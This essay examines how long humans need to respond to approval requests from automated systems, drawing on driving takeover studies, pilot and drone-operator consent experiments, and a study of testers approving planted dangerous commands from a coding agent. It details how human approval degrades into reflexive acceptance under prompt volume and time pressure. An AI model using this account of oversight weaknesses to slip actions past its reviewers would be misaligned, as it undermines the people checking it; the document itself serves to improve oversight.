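Eriksson and colleagues sorted the simulator times and the road times from fastest to slowest, found a strong correlation between the two lists, and concluded that simulators are a good guide to relative differences. But two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly, so the result shows only that the times had a similar spread. It isn't evidence that something that slows drivers in a simulator, such as holding a phone, slows them by the same amount on the road.

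Companies testing automated cars have reported even shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were mostly test drivers whose job was to watch the car and step in, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner absorbed in a film would respond.

People in experiments also know that a request is coming. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers got one at least every 45 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second sooner. The effect is probably much larger in an office, where someone expecting a request can stay at her desk. The experiments also don't include absences such as lunch breaks, which cause the most important delays for the shop's agent.

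The shop should therefore measure its own response times. If real requests are rare, it can send a few harmless test requests at different times of day, through the same channel and with the same alarm as real ones. The operator should know that tests happen but not when. If requests sent at 12:40 usually go unanswered until after one o'clock, the shop needs a deputy on duty at lunchtime.

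## Whether more time produces better decisions

A long response window is useful only if the person spends some of it judging the request. The formula for calculating waiting times assumes this, because it values the operator's decision the same however she reaches it. In the shop example, her check was worth seven and a half minutes of failed payments, on the assumption that she would catch every bad fix. If she caught only 13.6% of them, her check would be worth about one minute. If she then took longer than that on average to answer, deploying the fix unchecked would do less harm than waiting for her.

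The 13.6% figure comes from a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which measured how often paid testers stopped a dangerous command when the company's coding agent appeared to ask for permission to run it.

### Planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured.

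The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode, the automatic check that can replace the user's approval, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 that it allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

The testers also did worse as their sessions went on. Even early in a session, they stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while the check's performance stayed level. The decline looks like the effect of too many requests, but tiredness would produce the same pattern. So would a difference between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

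Anthropic gave these results as a reason for making auto mode the default, a change that began on 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a command that deleted everything couldn't destroy anything they cared about. A developer working on her own database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

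Data from real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic's safety systems flagged some sessions for review in May and June 2026. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include the shop's payment fix.

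The study did not vary the response window. Claude Code's 60-second timer never applied to permission prompts, so the testers probably had as long as they liked to read each one. If so, a longer window would not have helped the 910 who approved the command. A short window might still be harmful, since the 143 who refused may have needed the time they took.

### Commands and plans

Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans. A plan describes the whole task before the work starts, and the user usually has an opinion about it. Permission prompts can appear hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, and most concern routine commands.

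A rejection rate shows how well people judge requests only if we know how many requests deserved rejection. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user would also reject only 3%, and a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't show that people read plans 13 times as carefully. The planted commands are better evidence because we know which ones deserved rejection. But the 39% rejection rate for plans does show that the same people, using the same product, often disagree with it when the question is worth their attention.

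Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts, and a longer response window makes no difference to requests that never appear. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Military researchers had seen people approve out of habit long before coding agents existed. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators approved or rejected attack plans for several simulated combat drones. The plans were usually right, and the operators came to accept them automatically. At higher levels of automation, the drones then destroyed more objects that weren't targets, and because the system required consent, a person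 had approved each of those attacks.

### Pilots under time pressure

There is also good evidence that hurrying people causes mistakes. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents each while responding to air traffic control instructions. The aircraft's automation proposed how to carry out each instruction, and the pilot could accept or reject the proposal. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot object or step in.

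*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) explains that the conflicts were of two kinds. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, for example an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect.

Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. In Olson (1999), *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation were both associated with poorer detection. The first result makes sense because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to check the instruction.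 The second is a reason not to assume that operators who distrust the automation will check it carefully.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how hurry leads to errors. A review of research found that people deciding under time pressure use less information, or use it more superficially, and tend to stick to one strategy. Olson's example is the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had accepted an unexpected offer of a more direct approach, which left them little time to prepare. They entered "R" for a navigation point called Rozo, but in the computer's database "R" meant a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft began to turn almost all the way round. They took nearly a minute to notice, and by then they were descending among mountains.

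More time would probably have helped at Cali, because the crew knew how to check their position and what a turn away from the airport meant. It would have helped less with some of the conflicts in the experiment. Olson gives the example of a flight computer that deletes the altitude limits for a descent whenever the pilot changes the runway. Pilots mostly check for the changes they expect, so a pilot who doesn't know about the deletion has no reason to look for it, however much time is available. In one simulator study Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because it was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

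These experiments therefore support a minimum response time more than a long one. A pilot needs enough time to make the checks she knows about, but after that a better display will probably help her more than another minute.

### Drone operators with a deadline

Only a few experiments have varied the length of a veto window. *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Ruff, Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2004) describes two of them, each with 16 people supervising simulated drones. The automation marked suspected targets in photographs and proposed new routes. Each operator worked under both a consent rule and a veto rule.

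In the first experiment, operators supervised two or four drones and had 40 seconds to veto a decision about a photograph and 15 seconds to veto a new route. The two rules produced similar results, and neither was consistently better. The operators rarely let the time run out. They spent about 12 seconds on each photograph under both rules, so the 40-second limit made little difference.

In the second experiment, the researchers shortened the windows. Operators supervised four drones and had either 15 or 40 seconds to decide on a photograph and either 10 or 15 seconds to decide on a route. They now had to judge routes by comparing two fuel levels and the drone's other resources. With the shorter windows, the automation made 12.4% of the decisions about photographs, up from 1%. Under the veto rule, operators with the shorter windows went through the photographs faster and rated the work harder.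 They were also less confident when time was short. Operators seem to have hurried to answer before the automation could make a mistake, although the researchers had expected the veto rule to reduce the workload.

Ruff and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy with the shorter windows. But with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the windows weren't very short. Operators who answered took about 12 of the 15 seconds for a photograph and 7 of the 10 for a route. The researchers would have had to cut the windows below those times to find the point at which judgement suffers.

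The 2004 experiments found no consistent difference between the consent rule and the veto rule, although a 2002 experiment favoured consent. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues later cited the 2002 and 2004 experiments as showing that the consent rule is better, which overstates the 2004 results.

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell tested operators who could ask for more time. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones that had to strike targets within set periods. An operator who was running late or expected to be overloaded could request a later strike time. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, and one made at the last moment was certain to fail.

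The researchers gave each group of three operators a different kind of computer support. One group's software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested which strikes to reschedule. When many unexpected events occurred, this group asked for the most delays and had the worst scores. The researchers concluded that the operators had become preoccupied with rearranging the future schedule and neglected what was happening now. The result is only suggestive, because each group had three people and operators who were already struggling may have asked for more time. But it is a reason to make extensions easy to request, because working out when to ask, for how long and with what chance of success gives the operator another task.

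Another group had up to 30 seconds to veto each weapon release. Across all groups, operators destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions, but the busy sessions also gave them more chances to make this mistake. The kind of support made no significant difference to these errors. In this experiment, how much was happening at once mattered more clearly than whether the operator had a veto.

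### Responding before understanding

Researchers can measure the gap between when a driver responds and when she is ready to drive. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as ending at the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel. A driver can make that input before she understands what the cars around her are doing.

TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, describes a simulator study of 79 drivers. Those who had been reading or watching video put their hands back on the wheel as quickly as those who had been watching the road, but then strayed eight or nine centimetres farther from the centre of the lane. Measuring only response times would have missed this difference.

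The buffer that Liang and colleagues recommend gives the driver time to recover after that first input. To judge whether it is long enough, researchers have to look at what she does next. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that a faster takeover isn't necessarily safer, and lists measures such as how hard the driver brakes, how much distance she keeps and how close she comes to a collision. A driver who grabs the wheel and brakes sharply has responded quickly, but she may cause a crash by doing so.

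Unlike a driver, who can correct her steering as she comes to understand the road, a person who approves a deletion usually can't correct anything, because the agent acts at once. Software could hold an approved action for a short time so that the person can withdraw her approval. E-mail programs already do this when they delay a message for a few seconds so that the sender can call it back. The delay would catch only the mistakes that people notice before it ends.

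A slow answer can be a good sign, though it doesn't prove understanding. In Ruff and Calhoun (2013), *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, people took longer to plan drone routes when the automation did more of the work, because they were checking suggestions that they knew could be wrong. Judging them by speed would have discouraged this checking, which was the most useful part of their job.

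### Fewer requests, better described

Suppose the shop's operator is reading the payment fix while payments continue to fail. A perfect check is worth seven and a half minutes of the fault, so another minute of reading is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of catching a bad fix by about 13 percentage points. The first few minutes may well do that, but the twentieth almost certainly won't. If the agent has already switched to the backup payment company, whose fees cost the shop a quarter as much as the fault, the extra minute needs to add only about three points. A long window is therefore easiest to justify where waiting does little harm, even if reading improves the decision only slightly.

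Changing the request may improve decisions more than allowing more time. Suppose a system asks an operator to approve a fix to a shop's payment service, mainly because she knows about the shop's bank, which is changing its own systems that afternoon. If the screen shows "Deploy fix to payment service?" above 200 lines of code, she may read every line without thinking of the bank. If it shows that the fix changes how the shop connects to the bank, she will probably remember the bank's changes within a few seconds.

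*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for agents at banks. At the level of autonomy where a person approves every important action, the request must show the specific resource that the action will affect. Ruff and Calhoun argue that the screen should also give the automation's reasons. Those reasons help a reviewer find a faulty step, but a fluent explanation could also persuade her to approve a bad action, so the screen should first show what the action will change.

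Sending fewer requests should also help if the number of prompts is the main reason for the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study. An automatic check can handle routine commands and leave the person with those that depend on something only she knows. But people who rarely make a kind of decision may get worse at it. TinyFish cites an observational study of four endoscopy centres, where the rate at which doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had worked regularly with AI assistance.

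Removing the deadline doesn't make the work interesting either. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed a teaching assistant's conversations with students. The tutors reviewed only five conversations a week, after the conversations had ended, so no request was about to expire. They still found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether it had any effect. Faas and colleagues didn't measure whether the repetition and uncertainty made the tutors miss more errors. Still, the shop's agent could easily tell the operator what happened after she refused a fix, which would give her a reason to read the next one.

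### Separating time from attention

An experiment could separate the effects of the response time limit and the number of requests by varying both. Researchers would give some people one minute to answer each request and others ten. Within each group, they would randomly assign people to see a dangerous request after either five or 50 harmless ones. If people with ten minutes caught more of the dangerous requests, time would be part of the problem. If people caught fewer after 50 harmless requests under either time limit, the number of requests would be part of it. Researchers could also compare requests that show a bare command with requests that plainly describe its effects, to test whether the content of the request matters.

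The researchers should also count the harmless requests that people refuse. Otherwise, someone who refuses everything would look like an excellent reviewer. After some requests, they could ask the person what the action would have done, since people may refuse a harmful command for the wrong reason.

If each person sees one planted request, such an experiment needs about 535 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 13.6% to 20%. Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been almost enough to compare two response windows, but not to vary the number and content of requests as well. Planting several requests per person would reduce the number of people needed, but people who find one will look harder for the next. That extra vigilance may be welcome in a real workplace. Airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons among the real bags partly to keep screeners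 alert.

A company that can't run an experiment can still learn from its logs. Hsu and colleagues would reject a bank's claim that people supervise its agent if the approval records show reflexive acceptance. Approval times are hard to interpret, because an expert may recognise a routine command in a second, and a person who approves slowly may have been doing something else. A one-second approval of a 200-line change is stronger evidence of reflexive acceptance.

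The shop could supplement its logs by planting a few bad requests that can't run even if someone approves them. For each wrong answer, it should note how much of the window remained. If the operator usually approved a bad fix in ten seconds with fourteen minutes left, a longer window wouldn't help, and the shop should rewrite its requests or send fewer of them. If she usually approved it in the last few seconds, while still reading, she needs more time.
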